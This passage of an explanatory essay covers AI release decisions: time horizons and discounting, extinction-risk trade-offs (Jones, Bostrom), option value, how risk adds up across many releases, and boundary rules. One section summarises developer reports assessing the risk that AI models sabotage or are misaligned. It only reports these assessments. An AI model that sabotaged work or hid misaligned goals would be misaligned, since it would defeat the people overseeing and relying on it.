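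The alternative is to monitor new techniques and withdraw the model if one of them makes it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues point out that this works only while the weights are secure. They also want outside auditors to check continuously whether a safety case still holds, and regulators to revoke approval if it does not.

A longer period of use also gives rare failures more chances to happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in a million ends in a dangerous failure. Testers who run 100,000 conversations have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. If customers have ten million conversations a day, about ten of those will fail dangerously.

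### Release now or wait five years?

How far ahead an assessor looks can decide whether a developer should wait. Suppose a release would bring benefits of B a year, so that waiting T years costs TB. Waiting would lower the chance of a disaster by d, and the disaster would cost L. Waiting then prevents an expected loss of dL, and releasing now is better if

TB > dL.

In this invented case, T is 5 years, B is 1 unit a year, and waiting lowers the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, so d is 0.02.

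| Loss in a disaster (L) | Cost of waiting (TB) | Expected loss prevented (dL) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2 | release now |
| 250 | 5 | 5 | equal |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | wait |

Two assessors can agree about the model, the benefits and the value of more safety work but disagree about the loss, L. One counts only people alive today and puts L at 100. The other adds 900 for the later generations who would never live if the disaster wiped out humanity. Counting those generations changes B much less, because they would have the technology whether or not their ancestors waited five years for it.

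The discount rate can make just as much difference. To discount is to give a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes. If a disaster would cost 10 units a year for ever and the annual discount rate is r, the loss is worth 10/r today. At 10 per cent that is 100, and at 1 per cent it is 1,000. The assessor who discounts at 10 per cent therefore favours release, while the one who discounts at 1 per cent favours waiting. (This leaves aside any discounting within the five years.)

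However, a large L is not enough to justify waiting. If five years of work would lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, waiting would prevent an expected loss of just 2 even when L is 1,000, so the developer should release.

### Jones: how much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares the economic benefits of AI with the risk of human extinction. In its simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

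If the annual risk of extinction is 1 per cent, each person's expected loss from another year of AI is 1 per cent of something worth six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 per cent, so society should continue. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent and society should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is. The discount rate makes no difference here, because growth and extinction affect all later years in the same proportion.

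As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and eventually even a 1 per cent risk is too high. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure as γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, society should use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling, and society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4 per cent.

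In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once, and he calculates the highest risk worth accepting. He also considers what happens if AI cuts the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% annual growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% annual growth, half the death rate | 57.2% | 29% | 26.5% |
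| Unlimited consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption, half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

Looking further ahead can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, and then lowers the discount rate to give the distant future more weight. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen lives, but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent if AI halves the death rate.

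The rise comes from how Jones values the future. His effective discount rate is the ordinary rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. In the second case it is 0.55 per cent without AI and 0.05 per cent with it. A future discounted at one-eleventh the rate is worth about eleven times as much, so society would gamble on it even with about a one in eleven chance of survival.

Part of that elevenfold gain comes from population growth, because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die. To show that his point doesn't depend on this, Jones considers a world in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long. The acceptable risk is then up to 50 per cent, compared with 91 per cent before. That is still very high, but the drop shows that the exact figure depends heavily on assumptions about population.

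Jones says the paper is not meant to settle whether to shut AI down. It leaves out safety research, which could make delay worthwhile. It also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people would think extinction worse and accept less risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include a pause. An August 2025 update corrected an error in the code, and the new results include cases in which some pause is best.

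### Bostrom: how long should people wait?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will die without some great medical advance.

He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. With a probability x of failure, launching now increases life expectancy if

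(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Discounting also lowers the break-even risk. At 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years about 18, so the break-even risk falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. This is consistent with his tables, where, if safety never improves, launching immediately is the best option at a 20 per cent risk and never launching is the best at 50 per cent.

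These figures are for a choice between now and never. Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the formula gives a negative number, the launch should happen at once.

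Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. At first, waiting reduces it at a rate of about 2.1 percentage points a year. But 2.5 per cent of people die each year, and each of them loses an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of such a life by about 2 points a year. Waiting is therefore slightly better at first, but waiting longer than 8.1 months does not help. The table shows how other assumptions change the best wait.

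| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch | launch now | 6.7 years |
| The same, but each extra year of life adds less value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

In the first two rows, discounting lengthens the wait by making distant centuries of life count for less. But when life after a launch is twice as good, a higher discount rate can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. At a 50 per cent risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 3 per cent shortens the wait from 7.7 to 6.7 years. An assessor therefore can't call a high discount rate cautious or reckless without knowing the model's other assumptions.

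Medical progress from other sources would also change the answer. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years might make sense, because most people alive now could still expect to see the launch.

Bostrom's model leaves out future generations. The deaths that count so heavily against waiting do not threaten humanity's survival, because new people are born. Suppose that other dangers give humanity a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year (an invented figure), and that a successful launch would remove them. If the only aim is for humanity to survive, the same method gives a wait of about 29 years instead of eight months. At Bostrom's death rate, about half the people alive today would have died by then.

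Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays can in theory be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* does not give extinction this special weight, and it disputes the case for delay based on Bostrom's earlier essay.

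### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only living people and almost ignores what they want apart from their own well-being. Häggström thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. That requirement doesn't depend on his claim about what most people would choose, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

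Häggström also points out that launching immediately is sometimes the best choice in the model, even at a 95 per cent risk. This happens when there is no discounting and waiting would make the launch little or no safer. With 3 per cent discounting and no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch. These opposite results are a good reason not to rely on any single version of the model.

In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answered that people who care about their grandchildren may want to wait, while people who care about their parents may want to hurry. His calculation omits the wish for humanity to continue, which is one of the largest reasons for waiting. He left that to a separate analysis, which he says he may never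 write.

Another commenter argued that earlier generations, reasoning in the same way, would have staked humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he sees the interests of living people as only one part of ethics, but one worth studying separately. He added that governments act more as if they served their current citizens than as if everyone who might ever live counted equally. The commenter agreed but pointed out that a government can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction, and that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste. The commenter seems right, and even a modest weight on future people could make L much larger.

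Another objection is that the model treats death as the worst outcome. If a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Some replied that servitude would no longer make economic sense if machines did every job better, but others answered that the powerful might want to dominate people for its own sake. If such futures are likely enough, the acceptable risk is lower than Bostrom estimated.

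Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He warns that a badly run pause could push development into less careful countries or military projects, or become permanent. He suggests building the system quickly, then pausing before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so a pause of months or a few years at that stage would achieve more than one now. This approach treats development and deployment as separate decisions, but it assumes that a finished system is safe enough to study and that its owners will be willing to wait.

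### Keeping the option to change course

So far, the choice has been between releasing now and releasing at a fixed later date, but a developer that waits may also learn more and change its plan. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this kind of choice for a wilderness that someone wants to develop. Nobody can restore the wilderness after building on it, but a government that leaves it alone can still allow building later, when it may know more about what the wilderness is worth. The chance to learn before deciding gives preservation an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

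The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and the decision-maker might learn more by waiting.

In an invented example, a model has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and is otherwise dangerous. Using a safe model brings 10 units of benefit, while publishing the weights of a dangerous one does 30 units of harm. Waiting a year loses 1 unit and reveals whether the model is safe. The developer could also keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model there, so that it could withdraw a dangerous model after only 3 units of harm.

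| Plan | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Wait a year, then publish regardless | 9 | −31 | 1 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Offer access now, withdraw it if dangerous | 10 | −3 | 7.4 |

Publishing now is better than never releasing the model, which is worth 0, and better than waiting if the developer ignores what it learns. If the developer can act on what it learns, waiting is much better. The ability to learn and change course is worth 6 units, the difference between waiting with that ability and waiting without it.

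The fourth plan is best here because it brings the benefits immediately and keeps the option to stop. But published weights may be more useful than server access, for example to researchers who need to study or modify the model. If server access brought only 8 units of benefit, the fourth plan would be worth 5.8, and waiting before publishing would be better.

The argument for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Laboratory tests can similarly provide information about a model without a release. Other facts emerge only when large numbers of people use the model, so waiting alone won't reveal them. A limited release can reveal them while still allowing the developer to withdraw the model.

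Bostrom adds safety tests to his model and finds that the best plan is then a rule for responding to the results, rather than a fixed launch date. A system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe passes each imagined test 80 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk passes 90 per cent of the time, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. Repeated failures are more informative and should delay the launch, but Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

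A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them if later results show the model is dangerous. Its assessment has to cover whatever people may do with the copies for as long as anyone keeps them, including fine-tuning and scaffolding that nobody has invented yet. So it made sense for OpenAI to test, before publishing gpt-oss, how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can reassess it as techniques improve and withdraw it if necessary, but it can't withdraw stolen copies of the weights.

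Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what has already happened. Users keep the instructions and software they obtained, and rivals keep any models they trained on its outputs. The option to withdraw is therefore most useful when harm builds up slowly and someone is likely to notice it early, and of little use if one conversation is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Waiting can close off options too. A patient who dies during a five-year delay can't benefit from a later cure, and a company that loses its lead may not be able to influence its rivals afterwards. An assessor who gives extra value to keeping options open has to count the options each plan would lose, including those lost while the developer waits.

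## Is each release judged alone or together with the others?

A developer can reassess each model on time, keep the option to withdraw it and still take on too much risk in total, because it releases many models. Suppose each release has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. One release causes no catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and n releases cause none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

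1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses an invented p of 0.1 per cent.

| Releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

A board that would never approve a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe in one vote could approve it over a hundred votes without noticing. The formula assumes that each release adds a separate risk. If a new model replaces an old one on the developer's servers, the old model's risk mostly ends when the new one's begins, so the total grows more slowly. Published weights stay in circulation, so their risks accumulate.

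### When releases fail together

Releases from one company are rarely independent. They may share training methods, filters and a safety team, so one hidden flaw can affect them all. If all the risk comes from a shared flaw, either all hundred releases fail or none does, and the chance of a catastrophe is only 0.1 per cent. If half of each release's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from flaws of its own, the chance is about 4.9 per cent.

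All these cases average one failure per thousand releases. When failures share a cause, they happen on fewer occasions, but many happen at once. This is better if a single failure would destroy everything, since a second could do no more damage. It is worse if society could recover from one failure but not from a hundred in the same month.

If each of a hundred releases really has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is no more than 10 per cent, even if the releases share causes of failure. But the safety team may have made the same mistake in every assessment. If it has underestimated each risk by a factor of ten, the true figure is 1 per cent per release, and a hundred independent releases have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

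A release can also become more dangerous because of the others. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2024 that people can misuse combinations of models that each seem safe alone.

### A limit per release or a shared budget

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses how to set limits on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies mostly set limits on capabilities instead. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, but they were free to define those thresholds by what a model can do. A capability limit applies to each model separately, so ten models that each fall just short of it all pass, however much risk they create together.

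Koessler and colleagues point out that the less a risk limit covers, the stricter it has to be. For example, rocket launches in the United States once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined later replaced them. The total risk allowed stayed about the same, but a launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two would fail under the old limits and pass under the new one.

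Risk also adds up over time. Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A hypothetical fleet that flew 50 million hours a year exactly at that limit would have about a 5 per cent chance of such a failure each year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit covering twelve months might suit companies' annual planning, though it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

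They apply this reasoning to kinds of harm and periods of time, but it also works for releases. A company that wants to keep the total risk from a hundred independent releases at 1 per cent has to limit each to about 0.01 per cent. If it makes two hundred releases instead, the total risk roughly doubles, even though every release was within the limit.

A company can avoid this by setting a budget, a fixed total from which it subtracts the risk of each release. This also stops it from splitting a release into smaller ones to stay under its limit, because two half-sized releases use as much of the budget as one full-sized release.

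Setting a risk budget for each company leaves the same problem across the industry. If five companies each create an independent risk of 1 per cent, the combined risk is 4.9 per cent, and every new company adds to it. Each company can add a tolerable amount while nobody tracks the total. Only a budget for the whole industry would prevent this, and someone would have to divide it among competitors.

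Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Other industries have no single standard for AI regulators to copy. Depending on the industry and country, regulators accept an annual chance of between one in a million and one in 100 billion that an accident will kill 1,000 people.

The main objection to any such budget is that nobody can estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and treat them as only one consideration in a release decision. They also warn that strict limits reward companies for low estimates. A shared budget could make this worse, because a company that understated one model's risk would have more of the budget left for the next. Outside assessors would help, and so would breaking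 a threat into steps, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, and having different people estimate each step without seeing the total.

Two other proposals come closer to a shared limit. Clymer and colleagues propose safety cases that cover all the systems a developer operates in a given setting, and Alaga and Chen want developers to plan for the combined risk of many models.

### Samuelson's bet

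Grouping can matter even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel a $100 loss more than a $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

Samuelson proved that the colleague's two answers can be inconsistent, even though they seem sensible. A hundred bets bring in $5,000 on average, and he would lose money only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, a chance of about 1 in 2,300. But suppose he has played 99 times and can skip the last toss. He now faces a single bet, which he would refuse, so he must prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

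The proof assumes that he would refuse a single bet no matter how much he had already won or lost. Someone who refuses the bet today but would accept it if he were $5,000 richer can take the hundred bets without contradicting himself.

Samuelson's colleague could also afford to lose. Repeating a bet makes gains and losses likely to come out near their average, but only if the player can keep playing after a loss. The same reasoning applies to small accidents that a company can pay for and learn from, but not to a hundred releases that each risk human extinction, because no number of successful releases can make up for one that causes it.

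### Choices that look good one at a time

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, tested how people handle just two choices. They gave 53 people, mostly students at University College London, both of these on the same page and told them that the results would be added together:

- A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25 per cent chance of gaining £10;
- C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75 per cent chance of losing £10.

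Many people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but would rather gamble than accept a sure loss, so they choose A and D. But B and C together are better than A and D together in every case.

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
| B and C | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

With real money at stake, 28 per cent of participants chose A and D, giving up 10p for nothing. When Rabin and Weizsäcker showed another 45 people the four possible combinations with the totals already calculated, none chose A and D. They also surveyed Americans using hypothetical dollar amounts a hundred times as large. In that survey, 66 per cent chose A and D when they saw two separate choices, and 6 per cent did when they saw the combinations.

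Combining the choices helped less in another pair of gambles, where 29 per cent of people still picked the inferior combination after seeing the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain this result. They also estimated that people made about 89 per cent of their decisions one at a time, but that figure relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same attitude to risk.

These were individuals choosing between sums of money, but a company that divides its decisions among teams can easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a cautious biology team gives up a feature worth 10 units to avoid a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster, while a bolder cybersecurity team accepts the same risk of an equally severe disaster for a feature worth 5. If the company reversed both decisions, it would gain 5 units at the same risk. Koessler and colleagues give this kind of inconsistency as a reason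 to measure different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths.

### The moral proxy problem

In these experiments, one person made all the choices, so combining them was clearly right. With an AI system, a user may face a single choice while the designer decides how thousands of copies will choose. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the user and the designer can reasonably want different things from the same system. She uses the term "moral proxy problem" to describe the question of whom the system should act for.

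In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She bases this on intuition rather than a survey.

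Suppose a designer has to set one policy for a hundred such cases, all independent. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is about 1 in 2,300. That chance is the same as in Samuelson's bet because the gamble has the same structure, with the rescue team saving either two more people or one fewer than under the safe option in each case. Thoma concludes that a designer who chose the safe option all hundred times would be unreasonably cautious.

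In her other example, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that would kill two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 instead of 0.003), but a driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

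A designer who acts for users should therefore let the system be cautious, perhaps with a setting that each user can adjust. Thoma mentions another possible rule for acting on behalf of someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, which is to adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. A designer who acts for society as a whole should instead decide by average outcomes.

Thoma finds drawbacks either way. If designers follow users, more people will almost certainly die overall. If they follow the averages, companies or governments will impose choices that individuals used to make, and users may have to live with the memory of a gamble they would never have taken. She thinks sharing responsibility between users and designers does not solve this, because someone still has to decide whose view of the problem to use before the system can be programmed.

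Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* addresses the same question for AI agents. It distinguishes an agent that acts as its user's proxy from one that is more like an off-the-shelf tool. It adds that developers have their own interests and moral duties regarding how much risk their agents take.

### How many choices are enough?

The designer's case for ignoring risk depends on the number of choices and on how much better the risky option is. Thoma also considers a version in which the risky option has only a 34 per cent chance of saving three people. It saves 1.02 people on average, slightly more than the one saved by the safe option. Across 100 cases, always choosing the risky option would save fewer people than always choosing the safe one about 46 per cent of the time. That chance would fall below 0.5 per cent only with more than 30,000 independent cases. A designer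 with only a few hundred cases to decide therefore has little more reason than the user to ignore risk.

The cases must also be independent, as Thoma assumes, but copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the 50 per cent figure reflects doubt about whether the model can handle this kind of accident at all. All the teams sent to the second accident would then succeed or fail together, so the risky policy would have an even chance of saving 300 people or nobody, compared with 100 for certain. The designer would face the same gamble as the user on a larger scale, and repetition would not reduce the risk.

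A release decision can have the same structure. A product team that sees one launch is like the user, and the board that sets policy for every launch is like the designer. The board can ignore small, unrelated risks that might worry a product team, but it has more reason than the team to worry about a flaw that all the products share.

### Does grouping matter to someone who goes by averages?

Thoma's user and designer agree if both always maximise expected value. If the risky rescue saves half a life more on average in one case, it saves fifty more on average in a hundred cases, so both prefer it. This holds even if the cases are not independent, as long as the total value is the sum of the values of the individual cases.

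Her problem therefore exists only if it is reasonable to be cautious about lives themselves. Someone may be cautious about money, preferring £100 for certain to an even chance of £300, because the first £100 is more useful to them than the next £200. That explanation doesn't apply to the rescue centre if the third life saved is worth as much as the first. Thoma replies that some decision theorists, such as Lara Buchak, now defend theories that allow caution even when each extra gain is worth as much as the last.

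Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants looked at each choice alone. Those who chose A and D were worse off by their own standards, and hardly anyone who saw the totals for those gambles made the same choice. An expected-value maximiser might answer that people are cautious only because they look at choices this way, but a rescue coordinator who faces such a decision once in a lifetime has no others to combine it with.

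Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that one other group can safely make independent choices separately: people with constant absolute risk aversion, who would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble however much they already had. In an invented example, a coordinator values each further life saved half as much as the one before. Saving one person is worth 0.5, and an even chance of saving three is worth half of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or about 0.44, so the coordinator chooses the certain rescue. They would do so in all hundred cases, despite being almost sure to save more people by gambling. These choices are consistent, but few people would defend them when lives are at stake.

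Grouping can still change what an expected-value maximiser does, for other reasons. Suppose each of a hundred releases brings 1 unit of benefit and has a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster costing 500 units. Each is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the company should make them all. If it also has a budget that allows no more than a 5 per cent total chance of disaster, it has to stop after 51. (All these numbers are invented.)

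The company may also overlook an option that is worthwhile only for the whole group. A monitoring system that cost 20 units and halved the risk of every release would save 0.25 units per release. It would save 25 units over a hundred releases, but an assessor who looked at one release at a time would reject it because no single release would justify the cost.

An assessor also can't simply add the values of two releases when the effect of one depends on the other, as in the omelet example. A hospital can cope with losing either its main power supply or its backup, but not both, so the assessor has to value two releases together if one could disable the main supply and the other the backup.

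### One model or the whole company

Anthropic publishes both kinds of assessment. A system card covers a new model, while Anthropic described its February 2026 Risk Report as "a risk assessment of Anthropic's activities as a whole".

Anthropic has assessed its models for sabotage and misalignment both together and individually. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covered only Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered only Claude Mythos Preview.

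| Date | What the assessment covered | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | models deployed by summer 2025 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | the whole company | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | the whole company | low |

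Widening the assessment from one model to the whole company did not change the risk rating in February. This is not surprising, because the company-wide report also concentrated on Opus 4.6 and made largely the same argument. The long misalignment section of Anthropic's August report also concentrated on two models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, with about a page on the others. The rating rose in August because of security incidents, not because Anthropic added up the risks of more models.

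Focusing on the strongest model is reasonable if that model does most of the sensitive work. Opus 4.6 did so inside Anthropic, which made the focus reasonable for assessing sabotage risk there. The approach is less reliable for misuse, because an attacker may prefer a weaker model with fewer safeguards. In its February assessment of known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic therefore examined both Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that knew noticeably less biology and chemistry but lacked the filters that protected Opus 4.6. A series of system cards, each about the newest model, could easily miss this weakness.

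Anthropic does not add up the risks in either kind of document. In February it assessed four threats separately and concluded that the risk from each was low. If "low" meant a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe (an invented figure), the chance of at least one catastrophe from four independent threats would be 3.9 per cent. Verdicts in words cannot be added, so a reader cannot tell whether four low risks make a low total. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research separately, so its reviews do not give a combined risk either. Jurkovic and colleagues covered only the misalignment section.

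Anthropic's proposals for legislation would keep both kinds of document. Developers would publish a system card whenever they released a covered model or added a major new capability, and a regular risk report on their overall position. In a footnote to its scaling policy, Anthropic also suggests that under a future system of outside oversight, a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. That would save a lot of repeated work, but the developer would have to state how many models the analysis covers, because a risk that is acceptable for one model may not be acceptable for fifty.

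## By what rule should the boundary be chosen?

How many models to assess together is also a boundary choice, and somebody has to justify it. Savage offered no general rule for such choices, but there are at least four candidates. This section tests each one on the same case, using only invented numbers.

A developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It can release the model now or hold it back for a year. A rival already sells a slightly weaker model. The table shows what people would do with both companies' models over the year.

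| | Developer releases | Developer holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits from repairing software | 10 | 5 |
| Harm from criminals' attacks | 12 | 9 |
| Net value | −2 | −4 |

If the developer withholds its model, some of the people who repair software and most of the criminals will use the rival's model instead. Release is therefore better by 2, although the year's outcome is bad either way.

### Widen the boundary until nothing left out could change the verdict

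This rule applies the reversal condition directly. The assessor starts with the obvious effects, looks for others, and stops once the effects still outside the boundary could not plausibly outweigh release's lead of 2.

A sensitivity analysis shows which estimates to examine more closely. The assessor changes one at a time, within the range that informed people find plausible, and checks whether the ranking changes.

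| Estimate | Plausible range | Release's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Extra benefits from release (5) | 4 to 6 | +1 to +3 |
| Share of attacks that would happen anyway (75%) | 50% to 100% | −1 to +5 |
| Harm if the rival rushes out a new model in response (0) | 0 to 1 | +1 to +2 |

Only the share of attacks that would happen anyway can reverse the verdict by itself. If that share is below about 58 per cent, release adds more than 5 units of harm and becomes the worse option. But changing one estimate at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Lower benefits or a rushed launch by the rival would each leave release ahead by 1, but the two together would eliminate its lead.

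The developer could pay for a study of how easily criminals switch models. Suppose the share is equally likely to be 50 or 100 per cent. Without the study, the developer releases and gains 2 on average. With the study, it releases only if the share is 100 per cent, so it gains 5 half the time and nothing the other half, or 2.5 on average. The study is therefore worth at most 0.5, minus anything lost while waiting for it. If the two possibilities were 60 and 90 per cent, release would be better in both cases, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

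The rule is hard to apply to effects that may be enormous and could be good or bad. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used such effects to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. The MIT course handout *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out his argument. Many acts, including trivial ones, affect who is born, and each new person affects countless others. The consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total. If rightness depends on all the consequences, hardly anyone can tell whether an act is right, and we couldn't even say that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we obviously can, Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false.

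A release that changes the working hours of thousands of engineers will almost certainly affect who is born. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), rejects the assumptions that such effects fade over time and that the good and bad ones cancel out. They may not fade, because a child born from a chance meeting may do far more good or harm than whatever caused the meeting. And if an act has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit, their total will be about 80 units away from zero on average, which is far more than release's lead of 2.

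Greaves's own answer is that people should decide by expected value, which depends on what they have reason to believe and not on how things turn out. *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft by Parfit (1988), illustrates the difference. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and the water is rising. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the opposite, and closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third is certain not to be the best choice in hindsight, but it saves nine people, while each of the others saves five on average.

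An assessor who goes by expected value can leave out many unforeseeable effects. For example, helping an old lady across the road might somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Greaves argues that for every such story there is an equally plausible one in which failing to help her has the same result, so the two cancel exactly.

This reasoning assumes that possibilities are equally probable when the evidence does not distinguish between them. Lenman and many others reject this principle because it can contradict itself. Someone who knows only that a book's cover has a single colour might give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or one tenth (red or one of nine other colours). Greaves concedes that the principle can't hold without restrictions, but she thinks it clearly holds for precise mirror images such as the two stories about the old lady.

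Other effects have no equally likely opposite to offset them. A charity that hands out bed nets saves children from malaria and may increase the population as a result. Greaves notes that there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad, that this effect may be larger than the benefit to the children, and that nobody knows how to weigh the arguments. She calls this complex cluelessness. Anthropic's discussion of whether faster AI progress is dangerous has the same structure, with three reasons on each side.

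Suppose that releasing the software model would also speed up the whole industry, and that this would be worth either +10 or −10. If well-informed people put the chance that it is good anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, the expected effect is between −4 and +4, so release's lead is between −2 and +6. Greaves considers three views of what a person with such a range of probabilities may do:

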